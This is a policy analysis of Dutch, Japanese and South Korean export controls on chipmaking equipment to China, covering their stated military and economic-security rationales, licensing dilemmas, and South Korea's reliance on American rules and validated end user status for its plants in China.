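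The technical limits in this round closely match those in the Dutch order, which had appeared less than three months earlier. Both governments now control:

- inspection machines that find defects of 21 nanometres or less, including those with an electron beam that resolves 1.65 nanometres or better
- tools that measure alignment to within 0.5 nanometres and can switch wavelength within 25 milliseconds
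- equipment that raises an immersion scanner's hourly output by 1% or more
- machines that deposit molybdenum or ruthenium with a metal source hotter than 75 °C and a chamber pressure of at least 4 kilopascals

The Dutch and Japanese ministries are unlikely to have independently chosen the same figures, down to hundredths of a nanometre. The match suggests a common draft but does not show who wrote it. Klever attributed the Dutch changes to "the latest technological insights" and did not mention coordination, while METI was more candid about it.

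In October 2025 Japan reformed its catch-all controls, which apply to goods that are not on its control list. METI's *補完的輸出規制の見直しについて* (2025) cites renewed security concerns about states, the growing military use of civilian technology, and Russia's use of Western parts in weapons. The reform tightens checks on machine tools, integrated circuits, radar and drone parts bound for most countries. Chipmaking machines are not among the goods selected for these checks, so METI still relies mainly on its control list for them.

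The revision of 14 February 2026 added no chipmaking machines either. It added modules built around reprogrammable chips and simplified the definition of advanced processors, according to METI's guide *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025). In *輸出貿易管理令の一部を改正する政令が閣議決定されました* (2025), METI justified adding the modules by citing agreements in the international export control regimes, and said the general purpose of its controls was to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the excessive build-up of conventional arms.

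Since 15 November 2025, the EU's common control list has included the most advanced immersion scanners from the Dutch list, so every member state must require a licence for them. The older scanners added in 2024 remain only on the Dutch list, under the Staatscourant's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025).

Japan's stated reason hardly changed over three years. The Dutch reason became vaguer but still centred on "advanced military applications". In the same period the United States moved from citing military use to citing AI leadership, and then to allowing chip sales in return for a share of the revenue, but neither ally rewrote its orders to match. The military reason could stay so constant partly because it sets no clear limit on the machines it covers. If helping to make advanced chips is enough to justify controls, the argument used for the newest scanners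 in 2023 also applies to older scanners, cleaning machines and mask software.

### What counts as military end use

European law defines military end use in Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation. The clause applies to destinations under an arms embargo and covers three cases:

- building the exported item into something on a member state's list of military goods
- using production or test equipment to develop, make or maintain such goods
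- using unfinished products in a plant that makes them

The EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration, and it is unclear whether that is enough to trigger the clause.

Under Japanese law, the criterion is whether an exported item may be used in the "development, manufacture or use" of weapons. METI's briefing sets out two tests that companies have had to apply since October 2025 when sending the selected goods to most countries. A sale meets the use test if the contract, other documents the exporter has received, or a message from the buyer shows that the item will be used for weapons work. It meets the user test if any of these shows that the buyer does such work or has done it before. If a sale meets only the user test, the exporter does not need a licence when the circumstances make clear that the item is for something else.

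The tests depend on what the exporter has been told. According to a question-and-answer sheet by METI (2025), a newspaper report that the buyer makes weapons does not meet the user test, and exporters do not normally have to search for documents they could have obtained. But if the sales department held a relevant document before shipment, the export was illegal, even if the company's compliance staff learned of it only later.

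These definitions fit a lathe that turns gun barrels better than they fit a scanner, because several steps lie between a scanner and a weapon. Suppose a fab uses a scanner to make a processor designed specially for a missile. If that processor counts as military goods, the scanner is production equipment for military goods and the European definition covers it. If the missile maker instead buys ordinary phone processors from a distributor and builds them into the missile, the processors have a military end use, but on a strict reading the scanner does not, because it made a civilian product. The link is weaker still if the army buys computers with civilian chips and uses them to simulate missile flights.

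The Dutch order of 2023 covers all of these cases because it does not rely on the legal definition of military end use. It requires only that a machine make chips that *can contribute* to advanced military applications. Nishimura's reason is similarly broad, since he spoke of the conversion of chips, not machines. Both governments' idea of military use in 2023 was therefore considerably broader than military end use in their own catch-all rules, which is a large part of why they needed a list.

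### One scanner, two products

In a hypothetical case with invented but plausible figures, a privately owned fab in China applies for one immersion scanner. The fab processes 40,000 wafers a month, mostly into phone processors, and gets about 500 good chips from each wafer. A Chinese weapons programme needs 100,000 chips a year. A year's supply would take 200 wafers, which the fab processes in less than four hours.

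A Dutch licensing officer starts with the names and addresses of the recipient and end user. The authorities can also ask for the sales contract and a signed end-use statement, and can draw on intelligence reports. From these, the officer can learn who owns the fab, whether it has known defence customers and what its owner says it makes. The officer can also be fairly confident that the scanner will stay where it is, because it is enormous and needs regular servicing by the manufacturer's engineers, who would notice if it moved.

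No document shows where the chips will go. The fab may sell them to a phone company, which sells its surplus to a distributor, which sells some to a firm that builds guidance systems. The fab's manager could therefore sign an end-use statement in good faith that turns out to be wrong.

Warning signs do not help much either. METI's examples include a small bakery that orders several powerful lasers, a buyer who will not say where a machine will be installed, and an order for an abnormal quantity of spare parts. A chip fab that orders a scanner has an obvious need for it, gives its address and wants the seller's engineers to install it. The checks can expose a buyer who lies about a machine, but they were not meant to catch an honest buyer whose chips reach a military user several sales later. METI conceded in its 2025 briefing that the blending of military and civilian industry had made it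 harder for exporters to confirm how a buyer would use their goods.

The officer could choose to refuse only fabs with known military ties, and both governments have described their controls in a way that fits this approach. The Dutch government assesses each application separately and says "this is not an export ban" (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). Japan's ministry, METI, publishes a list of foreign organisations that may be involved in weapons work. The list grew to 835 names in 15 countries and regions in 2025, and METI stresses that it is not an embargo list (METI, *大量破壊兵器等の懸念又は通常兵器の開発等、取引状況等の確認を要する外国・地域所在団体の情報を提供する「外国ユーザーリスト」を改正しました*, 2025).

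But if five Chinese fabs can make the chip and the officer refuses scanners only to the four with military ties, the weapons programme can go to the fifth, where it needs only four hours. Refusing particular buyers works when only those buyers would make what the weapon needs, which isn't true of a general-purpose processor. To be sure of denying the chips to the army, the officer has to refuse every fab in the country.

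This is a serious argument for treating China as a single buyer, but it is weaker than it seems, because refusing to sell China one more scanner would not stop its army from getting the chips it needs. If a weapon works with an ordinary phone processor, the army can take one out of a phone. If the weapon needs 200 wafers a year of a special chip, China can make them on immersion scanners it bought before the controls began.

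A refusal can limit the total number of advanced chips that China makes. A country-wide refusal therefore has a sound military basis if the armed forces need these chips in large quantities, they cannot buy them abroad, and the state can direct civilian fabs or data centres to serve them. The armed forces might need that many chips to fill data centres that train AI systems or run weapons simulations, for instance. Neither the Netherlands nor Japan made this argument in its orders. It would also have brought them close to Jake Sullivan's position, because a policy of limiting a country's whole output of advanced chips is hard to tell apart from a policy of holding its industry back.

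Nishimura's stated reason favours licensing exports to the phone-chip fab with no known defence customers, because he promised to allow exports where officials found no military risk. The Dutch officer has more room to refuse, because the 2020 framework also lets officials consider strategic dependence and technological leadership. Refusing on those grounds would be consistent with Schreinemacher's letters but would go beyond the military reason she gave in the order.

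### When the law asks for a security reason

This wording may reveal little about motive, because the law required it. The EU is responsible for trade policy, and Article 9 of its dual-use regulation lets a member state control extra goods only for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, or human rights. A Dutch order with the stated aim of protecting ASML's lead would have been open to legal challenge. The Japanese ordinance rests on Articles 25 and 48 of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which provide for licences where exports could hinder international peace and security.

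World trade law also gave the two governments a reason to cite military use. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade broadly forbids restrictions on exports, but Article XXI makes an exception for what a state considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. The cases it lists include trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply "a military establishment". China had already brought a complaint against the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. Government lawyers would therefore have wanted the word "military" in the text, whatever the ministers thought.

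The objection is largely right about the orders themselves. If the law allows only two grounds for an order, a minister's choice of one is weak evidence of what the minister wanted. When Schreinemacher said in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) that she had acted on "national security grounds", she was also stating the legal basis of her order.

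The best evidence that the governments did not cite military use only to meet a legal requirement is that they also cited it outside legal texts. Schreinemacher's letter to parliament, which needed no legal basis in trade law, put military use first. It also listed dependence and technological leadership, which she could not easily have put in the order. The cabinet had settled on those aims in 2020, so she did not invent the military concern to justify an order in 2023. However, American officials had been pressing the Dutch over EUV exports since about 2018, so the 2020 date does not show that the concern began with the Dutch government.

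Japan's government did not need a military reason to restrict exports, because the same Act also allows METI to limit them for economic and other reasons. Until late 2025, for example, the ministry used its export control order to restrict shipments of young eels. At the press conference where he announced the 23 items, Nishimura also announced a ban on exports to Russia of goods that would strengthen its industrial base. The politics were very different, since Russia was at war and under G7 sanctions, but the ban shows that Japanese ministers could openly restrict exports to one country's industry when they wanted to. They chose not to do this with chipmaking machines, and the choice was at least partly political. It is equally consistent with a government that was worried only about military use and with one that wanted to join Washington while giving Beijing as little offence as possible.

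The law did not dictate the details either. The regulation expressly allows human rights as a reason, and the Americans cited them when they pointed to AI surveillance, but the Dutch did not. The Dutch mentioned weapons of mass destruction in 2023 and later dropped the reference, although Article 9 had not changed. Because the ministers chose these details themselves, they are better evidence of what the government was prepared to defend than the words "public security", which the law required.

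Because the law requires a security reason for refusing an export licence, Dutch officials must be able to defend a refusal on those grounds, even if the government does not fully believe them. ASML or a Chinese customer can ask how a refusal protects public security when the buyer has no known link to an army, and citing a request from the United States would not be a sufficient answer.

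## Why South Korea held back

South Korea has neither adopted controls on chipmaking equipment as strict as the American ones nor refused to do so. Since 2022, Samsung and SK Hynix have followed American rules at their plants in China, while the South Korean government has negotiated over the terms and put off a rule of its own.

### Large plants, small toolmakers

The Dutch and Japanese governments had to weigh the sales their toolmakers would lose. South Korea had more to lose as an owner of factories in China that need a steady supply of foreign machines. AMRO's *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026), a study by a monitoring office for East Asian economies, gives these estimates from industry reports:

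| Plant | Owner | Product | Share of the owner's output of that product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | 30–40% |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | 35–40% |
| Dalian | SK Hynix, which bought it from Intel | NAND | 35–37% |

The two companies could not easily replace these plants. Seong-ho Sheen, a professor of international security at Seoul National University, said each had invested more than $30 billion in China by 2023, in the interview *How South Korea sees technology competition with China and export controls* (Solís and Sheen). By comparison, Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, was a $17 billion project.

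A memory plant also loses its value if it cannot install newer machines. NAND makers cut costs by stacking more layers of memory cells on each wafer, which requires better etching and deposition tools. Suppose a hypothetical plant stuck at 128 layers competes with one that stacks 256. The newer plant gets about twice as much storage from each wafer, so even if its wafers cost 40% more to make, its storage costs about 30% less per unit.

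China is also South Korea's largest chip customer. According to AMRO, chips made up 24.4% of all South Korean exports in 2025, and China and Hong Kong together have bought around 60% of the country's chip exports over the past decade. In *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production*, the Washington think tank ITIF puts 2024 chip sales to China alone at $46.6 billion, about a third of the total, compared with $10.7 billion to the United States. The difference between the 60% and one-third shares is probably due mostly to chips that pass through Hong Kong.

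South Korea matters to Chinese fabs more as a supplier of parts and materials than of finished machines. It is the second-largest exporter of chipmaking materials and parts to China, after Japan, according to a February 2024 report by a Korean government research institute, cited by Fortune. It also ranks second in silicon wafers.

### Refusal, company compliance and delay

A government can stay out of an ally's controls by publicly refusing to adopt them, by leaving its companies to obey the ally's rules while enacting none itself, or by saying it is considering the request and letting deadlines pass. Delay and company compliance often go together, because a Korean company that wants American tools has to obey American rules even while its government is still considering the request. The table shows which of the three approaches best describes the South Korean government's conduct in each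 period.

| Period | What Washington did | What Seoul did | Way of not joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to mid-2023 | Restricted tools for advanced fabs in China but gave the Korean plants a waiver | Passed no matching rule | Company compliance |
| Late 2023 to November 2024 | Widened the Korean plants' access to tools, then asked Seoul for controls of its own | Considered the request and asked for incentives | Delay |
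| December 2024 to August 2025 | Applied its own rule to Korean-made tools | Advised companies on how to follow the American rule | Company compliance |
| Since August 2025 | Withdrew the plants' special status and issued annual licences | Consulted companies and passed no matching rule | Company compliance |

At no date did Seoul openly refuse.

### Waivers and validated end user status

The October 2022 rule applied to fabs in China based on the chips they could make, so it threatened Korean-owned plants there as well as Chinese ones. Within days, the US government gave Samsung and SK Hynix a one-year waiver to keep receiving controlled equipment. The US government was concentrating at the time on the Netherlands and Japan, which made the machines it most wanted to control, and it put less pressure on South Korea.

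The waiver lasted one year, which is short for a company that plans a factory over a decade. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced it with a wider version of validated end user status. Under this programme, which dates from 2007, a committee of officials from several departments, including Defense and Energy, reviews a factory and the goods its owner wants to import. Once the committee approves, any supplier may ship those goods to that factory without a separate licence. SK Hynix's Wuxi plant had held this status since 2010 and Samsung's Xi'an plant since 2013.

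The Bureau of Industry and Security set generous new terms in *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023). The two plants could receive everything covered by American export law except EUV equipment and its special parts. Xi'an had to use the goods for NAND and Wuxi for DRAM, and both for civilian purposes only. The bureau also lifted its restrictions on American services for the plants. The rule had no expiry date and did not require South Korea to adopt controls in return.

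The bureau presented the change as a favour between allies in its press release, *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023). It said it had worked closely with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). A few days later, Washington tightened its other chip rules. South Korea's trade ministry expected this to have almost no effect on equipment because the plants already had approval, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Industry*.

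This arrangement suited both governments. Washington could limit what the plants received and remove them from the list if they broke the terms. Seoul protected its two largest chipmakers without passing a law that Beijing could object to. But the arrangement covered only Korean companies' purchases, and American officials had by then begun to worry about their sales.

### The request of 2024

American pressure on South Korea grew in the second half of 2023, when US officials began naming particular Korean companies. TrendForce's *South Korean Government Considering Cooperation with U.S. on Semiconductor Equipment Export Controls* (2024), which relays a report by the Korean news agency Yonhap, describes talks between the US Commerce Department and Seoul's trade ministry in February 2024. The Americans feared that Chinese fabs could buy from South Korea what American, Dutch and Japanese firms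 could no longer sell them. Yonhap's sources said that Seoul had not decided but was inclined to meet the demands "partially".

In March American officials discussed the request in more depth with President Yoon Suk Yeol's government. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Washington wanted limits on equipment and technology for making logic chips more advanced than 14 nanometres and DRAM more advanced than 18 nanometres, close to the thresholds in its own 2022 rule. Washington was also asking allies to restrict spare parts, chip chemicals and the servicing of machines already in Chinese fabs. The Americans hoped for an agreement before the G7 summit in mid-June.

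Cheong Inkyo, the trade minister, had told reporters that South Korea was using a multinational framework to review controls on goods such as chipmaking equipment, and that any new curbs would take months. A joint decision would make it harder for Beijing to punish South Korea alone, and Korean toolmakers would not lose orders to competitors in countries without controls. If Cheong meant the Wassenaar Arrangement, his position was close to a polite refusal, because Russia could block any addition to the control list. If he meant a smaller group of supplier countries, he was asking for roughly what the Netherlands and Japan had already done.

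South Korea had adopted no rule by the time the G7 summit ended. Later that year Washington was considering limits on sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that AI processors need, which SK Hynix and Samsung make. Cheong said in an interview, carried in the South China Morning Post's *South Korea seeks incentives from US to curb semiconductor exports to China*, that for countries and companies trying to comply in good faith "there should be some kind of carrots". A minister who had decided against controls would have had no reason to ask for incentives, so the remark suggests that Seoul was willing to join on the right terms, or at least wanted Washington to think so.

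### The American rule of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the United States applied its Foreign Direct Product Rule to chipmaking equipment from South Korea, which was not among the 33 exempt countries. South Korea's trade ministry told Asia Business Daily that the exempt countries either had controls equivalent to the American ones or had little to do with chipmaking equipment, and that South Korea fitted neither description. It was still not on the exempt list a year later.

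In a simplified example, a Korean and a Japanese company each want to sell a Chinese fab the same type of listed deposition machine, which contains a chip made with American tools. The Japanese company applies to its own trade ministry, while the Korean company needs a licence from Washington, where officials start from a presumption of denial. Both applications may well fail, and the Korean ministry remarked that the practical effect in exempt countries was similar, but the Korean company's sale depends on American officials rather than its own government.

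By not adopting a rule, South Korea gave up some control over its toolmakers' exports. But it also did not have to refuse sales itself, so China can blame the United States if a Chinese fab loses an order of Korean machines.

The ministry expected little harm to the toolmakers, because only a few Korean companies made machines advanced enough to be on the American list. The Korean plants in China would still receive supplies under validated end user status. The rule was more serious for HBM because it covered every type then in production, but Korean companies could still ship HBM already packaged with a logic chip. The ministry called the rule an independent American measure and said the two governments had consulted closely on it. It then opened advice desks to help companies comply.

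Four days after the announcement, the ministry met eight equipment firms, including SEMES, Wonik IPS and Jusung Engineering. The firms said the final rule had reduced their uncertainty and the talks with Washington had partly reflected their position, according to Asia Business Daily's *'US Export Control Emergency' Semiconductor Equipment Industry, "Government Please Take Active Role*. They mostly asked for help at home, such as tax credits and a law to support the chip industry.

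A political crisis in South Korea then made a national rule even less likely. President Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, the day after the American announcement, and parliament impeached him eleven days later. Acting presidents governed until Lee Jae-myung won the June 2025 election. They had little authority to make a decision that might provoke China, the country's largest trading partner.

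### The end of validated end user status

On 29 August 2025, less than three months after Lee took office, Washington announced that at the end of the year it would withdraw the status that had protected the Korean plants: Samsung's in Xi'an, SK Hynix's in Wuxi and the one in Dalian, which was still listed under Intel's name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) described the status as a "Biden-era loophole". The bureau argued that the status put American companies at a disadvantage because no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege.

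In 2023 the bureau had called the same privilege a national security partnership. In its 2025 press release, it gave a commercial reason for withdrawing the privilege and did not mention the Chinese army. The bureau also announced a new licensing policy, under which it would let the plants keep operating but did not intend to license equipment to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology.

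The paperwork was a small burden. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) estimated 1,000 more applications a year, at about half an hour each. The uncertainty hurt the companies more, because American officials could now refuse or delay any shipment.

For 2026, Washington replaced the status with annual licences that limit the quantity of equipment (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). The companies can replace a worn-out etching machine but cannot plan a new generation of memory around tools that Washington may not approve. AMRO's study found that periodic renewals discourage long-term investment. It also describes companies setting up parallel supply chains, separate engineering teams and different computer systems to comply with the American rules.

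SK Hynix's Dalian plant has become the main test of the policy. The company wants to install American tools in an empty cleanroom there. It sees this as using a building it already has, but American officials see it as an expansion or upgrade. In return, SK Hynix offered a plan for its American subsidiary, Solidigm, to spend $45 billion on two NAND factories in Marcy, New York, which would be partly funded by revenue from increased production at Dalian.

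Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August 2026, according to ifeng's *美国推迟SK海力士大连工厂设备出口许可 纽约450亿美元建厂计划遇阻* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The officials at first seemed eager for the planned $45 billion investment in a New York plant. But in late October Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, still opposed sending more American tools to China for upgrades or expansion. The department had neither granted nor refused the licences. It was negotiating separately with SK Hynix over a 2027 licence for the equipment needed to keep the Dalian plant running.

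In early December Solidigm dropped the New York plan. The licences had still not come through by 4 December, according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said that a weaker NAND market had also contributed, and a county official pointed out that a federal tax credit was about to expire. Even so, the case shows that an investment of this size gave a Korean company little bargaining power over the rules on machines. A few months earlier, the same bureau had been approving hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips for Chinese customers.

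### South Korea under President Lee

President Lee's government has continued to help companies deal with other countries' controls instead of adopting its own. On 28 April 2026 the trade ministry held its first "trade security dialogue" with ten companies and industry associations in chips, AI and quantum technology. Officials briefed them on American bills about chip exports and new Chinese rules on supply chains, the Electronic Times (2026) reports. The officials also went through proposals on these technologies in the international export control regimes, which suggests that Seoul still prefers controls agreed through those regimes.

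Yang Gi-uk, the official responsible for industrial security, said the government would put the national interest first and help chip exporters keep a commanding lead. The Electronic Times described foreign export controls mainly as a risk for Korean companies, which could be fined or blacklisted for breaking rules they struggled to follow.

The government has been negotiating with Washington over chip tariffs at the same time. Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan said in September 2026 that the talks rested on an understanding that South Korea would not fare worse than its competitors, according to The Korea Times' *Chip tariff talks with US based on understanding Korea won't be disadvantaged* (2026). The talks give Seoul a reason to avoid an open dispute over chipmaking equipment. They also give Washington another means of pressure, although there is no public evidence that it has linked the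 two issues.

Samsung and SK Hynix have prepared for American rules to tighten further. Both are evaluating etching machines from the Chinese toolmaker AMEC for their plants in China, according to Reuters sources cited in China Economic Review's *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chips as hedge against US controls* (2026). The tests began around 2024, when the companies were unsure whether Washington would keep letting them import American tools. They are also reportedly replacing some Chinese-made tools and parts in their supply chains with Korean, American and other products (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*). Both moves make sense as insurance, because the companies would need Chinese tools if Washington cut off supplies to their plants in China, and alternatives to them wherever it might object to Chinese equipment.

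The AMEC tests suggest that American controls could help the Chinese industry they were meant to hold back. If the controls push the Korean plants towards Chinese machines, the toolmakers that supply Samsung and SK Hynix will gain revenue and learn from some of the most demanding engineers in chipmaking.

Nam (2026) writes in *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map* that if Congress passes the MATCH Act, Washington could press Seoul to restrict its own equipment exports. The draft exempts equipment for existing foreign-owned plants in China, which could cover all three Korean sites, but it is unclear whether repairs and software updates are also exempt.

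### The reasons for holding back

Of South Korea's reasons for holding back, harm to industry was the most closely tied to the government's everyday work. Korean toolmakers already trailed their American, Dutch and Japanese competitors, and officials feared in 2024 that losing Chinese orders would set them back further. Yeo Han-koo, a former trade official whom President Lee Jae-myung later appointed trade minister, expected Seoul to seek a compromise that minimized its companies' losses.

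Despite this fear, the ministry was calm in December 2024, when it said that the American rule would affect only a few toolmakers. The likely reason is that the rule was narrower than Washington's earlier request. The rule covered listed types of advanced machine, few of which Korean companies make. The request also covered spare parts and chip chemicals, and South Korea is one of China's main suppliers of parts and materials. A Korean control as wide as Washington wanted would therefore have hurt many more companies than the American rule did.

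Officials also feared that Beijing would retaliate, as it had after South Korea agreed in 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile defence system. China objected that its radar could reach into Chinese territory. Over the following year, Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and Chinese authorities closed dozens of supermarkets belonging to Lotte, the conglomerate that had provided the site. Beijing never announced these steps as sanctions, which made them difficult to challenge.

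Chip plants are exposed to the same kind of treatment because they depend on local permits, electricity and customs clearance, any of which officials can slow without giving a political reason. South Korea also needs Chinese raw materials. ITIF reports that China supplied 47.5% of South Korea's rare earth inputs in 2024, and that Chinese exporters must identify their customers to the authorities before each shipment. Beijing could therefore identify the Korean companies that would suffer most if it refused shipments.

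When news of the American request broke in 2024, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he hoped South Korea would make "the right judgments and independent decisions". In November 2026 the state-run *Global Times* urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure (James Jungbok Lee, *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, 2026). Neither statement contained a specific threat, and since Seoul never adopted the controls, nobody can know how China would have responded. But even a modest chance of retaliation was a serious risk, because 30 to 40% of Samsung's NAND and of SK Hynix's DRAM and NAND was made in China.

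Analysts expressed doubt about American motives more often than officials did in their statements. Sheen argued in 2023 that the Cold War controls had served military security, whereas the new ones were driven more by economic competition, "as well as certain security concerns". He pointed to President Biden's promise to rebuild the American economy for the middle class.

Sheen also described a request that seemed to support his view. In 2023, when China was considering action against Micron, the American memory maker, the US government reportedly asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from selling more chips to China if Micron lost its customers there. This would have protected Micron's position and made Chinese retaliation less effective. It would not have kept advanced memory from the Chinese army, since China was trying to buy less of it from an American supplier. Washington could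 defend the request as solidarity against economic coercion, but it was asking Korean companies to give up sales for the benefit of an American competitor.

This doubt gained support in 2025, when the bureau withdrew validated end user status on the grounds that it put American companies at a disadvantage. But doubt about motives probably did not decide South Korea's position. Korean officials took the American concern about loopholes seriously enough to negotiate over it. Their recorded objections were about retaliation and losses, and the minister who asked for "carrots" was arguing about who should bear those losses.

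### The case for joining

ITIF argues that South Korea is protecting a Chinese market that it will lose anyway. China has put more than $150 billion of public money into chips, and its memory makers, CXMT in DRAM and YMTC in NAND, are catching up. As they improve, Chinese customers will buy less from Samsung and SK Hynix, just as foreign suppliers lost ground in solar panels and telecommunications. ITIF therefore wants South Korea to align its controls with American ones, ban transfers of technology that could have military uses, and seek protection from tariffs in return.

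Korean chipmakers have a commercial interest in such controls too. Sheen thought South Korea might therefore welcome American efforts to slow China's chip industry. 고 (2026) similarly writes in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* that the MATCH Act would burden the Korean plants in China but could also delay CXMT and YMTC, helping the Korean companies keep their hold on the memory market.

That interest does not necessarily favour a Korean rule, however. The machines that CXMT and YMTC need most come from American, Dutch and Japanese companies, whose governments already control exports of many of these machines. Samsung and SK Hynix benefit from those controls whether or not Seoul adds its own. A Korean rule would also expose their plants to retaliation. Korean controls would make the most difference to parts and materials, where Korean suppliers also have the most to lose.

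ITIF acknowledges part of this problem, warning that South Korea becomes more vulnerable to a sudden loss of Chinese materials as it moves closer to the United States. It proposes that the country find other suppliers while it aligns its controls. Seoul aims to cut its dependence on Chinese imports of key industrial materials from 70% to 50% by 2030. Until it gets closer to that target, ITIF's own warning is a reason to find those suppliers before tightening controls.

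Another argument for joining is that South Korean officials could then decide on Korean toolmakers' licences. If South Korea adopted equivalent controls, it could win an exemption from the American equipment rule, as the Netherlands and Japan did. But the exemption would not give Samsung or SK Hynix a right to American tools for their plants in China, because the United States would still control those exports under its own law. South Korea would therefore risk Chinese retaliation without securing the access its two largest chipmakers most need.

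## Economic security, technological leadership and the AGI race in allied reasoning

South Korea worried about its plants in China largely for reasons of economic security, a term that Dutch and Japanese ministers also use. Ministers in all three countries have also talked about technological leads and AI. Most of these remarks concern more ordinary matters than AGI, so they are weak evidence that the allies saw themselves as part of an American race to build it.

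### Four ideas that are easily confused

Economic security means protecting a country from harmful dependence on others and from losing key technologies. Technological leadership means staying ahead of competitors. A country can have either without the other. The Netherlands leads the world in lithography, yet its lithography company, ASML, depends on one German firm for its lenses and mirrors. A country with no chip industry can be fairly secure if it buys chips from several friendly suppliers.

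Military advantage from AI means having armed forces that use AI better than an opponent's. A government can seek it by developing its own systems or by keeping chips from the opponent. In an AGI race, states compete to build AGI first.

| Idea | What the government wants | Evidence that it holds the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Economic security | Safety from coercion through supplies, and no loss of key technologies | It studies its dependencies, pays for second suppliers and screens foreign takeovers |
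| Technological leadership | Companies that stay ahead of their competitors | It funds research, guards know-how and objects when a control costs its companies too much income |
| Military advantage from AI | Armed forces that use AI better than an opponent's | It names military uses of AI and restricts chips or machines because of them |
| AGI race | To see its own side build AGI first | It names AGI or something like it, expects the first builder to gain a lasting advantage and times its controls accordingly |

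A promise to keep a lead in AI could express any of the last three ideas, which differ in what a country loses by coming second. In an ordinary contest for technological leadership, the runner-up sells less, and in a military contest, a country with slightly worse AI has a slightly weaker army. People who believe in an AGI race expect the runner-up to lose far more, because the first state to build AGI could use it to pull further ahead or to stop others from catching up.

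In such a race, the value of a control depends on timing. If the United States would build AGI in 2030 and China in 2032, delaying China by a year would not change who came first. If China were instead on course for 2029, an eighteen-month delay would put the United States first. An official who wanted only a commercial or military lead would gain something from either delay. A government that controlled chipmaking equipment for the sake of an AGI race would therefore need at least a rough idea of when each side might succeed and how long the controls would delay China.

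### Dutch aims beyond military use

Besides preventing unwanted end use, the framework that the Dutch cabinet adopted in 2020 aims to avoid strategic dependence and keep technological leadership. Schreinemacher worded these aims slightly differently in two letters. In December 2022 she included preserving Western standards along with Dutch leadership (Dutch government, 2022), but in March 2023 she left out the standards and specified that she meant long-term dependence (Dutch government, 2023). Neither letter explains how refusing to sell a machine would serve these aims.

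The argument about dependence is presumably that Chinese fabs would buy Dutch machines, make chips more cheaply than anyone else and drive foreign competitors out of business. European companies would then have to buy from China, and Beijing could threaten to cut them off. In a May 2023 letter on strategic dependencies, the Dutch government (2023) said it judged the risk of a dependency partly by the likelihood of disruption, which rises when few suppliers control a market.

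The argument about dependence on Chinese chips is strongest for older ones, which go into cars and household appliances, because Chinese fabs have been adding capacity for them quickly. But the Dutch orders restrict the machines for advanced chips and do not control the dry scanners that print many of the older ones. Fear of dependence therefore explains little about which machines the orders cover, although an official could still consider it when deciding on a licence.

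The government used a different law when it acted on a dependence of this kind. In September 2025 the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952 to gain powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen, because he feared that its production and knowledge would leave Europe. Beijing responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips from China, and carmakers soon warned of shortages. Karremans suspended his order in November. The case, which was unrelated to advanced AI, is good evidence that the cabinet took economic security seriously.

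By 2026 the Dutch government was also worried about depending on American companies. In June two members of parliament asked about the worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models (Dutch government, *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*, 2026). Another set of questions that month concerned dependence on American AI firms. The Dutch government (2026) replied that it wanted to prevent anyone from using access to AI technology to pressure the Netherlands or the EU.

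These worries relate to a broader goal that the cabinet calls open strategic autonomy. The Dutch government (2025) defines this as the EU's ability to protect public interests and withstand shocks "on the basis of its own insights and choices", in cooperation with partners. A government with this goal might still prefer an American lead in AI to a Chinese one, but it would not want to depend on either.

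#### Whose leadership?

Jake Sullivan wanted the United States to have a lead over China in chipmaking equipment, while the Dutch aim is to keep ASML and other Dutch companies ahead of every competitor, including American and Japanese ones. Refusing an export license serves both aims when it stops a Chinese toolmaker from taking apart a Dutch machine and copying it, but the aims conflict when the refusal mainly deprives ASML of income it would have spent on research.

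Most Dutch statements about leadership come from letters about supporting the chip industry. In December 2023 the Dutch government described a leading position in crucial technology as a geopolitical lever. In May 2025 it called such leadership crucial for strategic autonomy, resilience and "military-technological advantage". Despite the reference to defence, the May letter was a call for investment, prompted partly by Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness.

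When the Government of the Netherlands announced the 2023 order, it spoke of leadership differently, saying that the country's leading position gave it an extra responsibility to prevent security risks. Leadership was a reason why the Netherlands in particular had to act, and the aim was still security.

Legal scholars have given more weight to the other two aims, avoiding dependence and preserving technological leadership. *Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty Through Trade Measures* describes the Dutch decision of March 2023 as a response to an American request, based on those two aims. This account fits the letter of that month, which says officials weigh all three aims, but it gives too little weight to the order, whose stated grounds are military use and public security.

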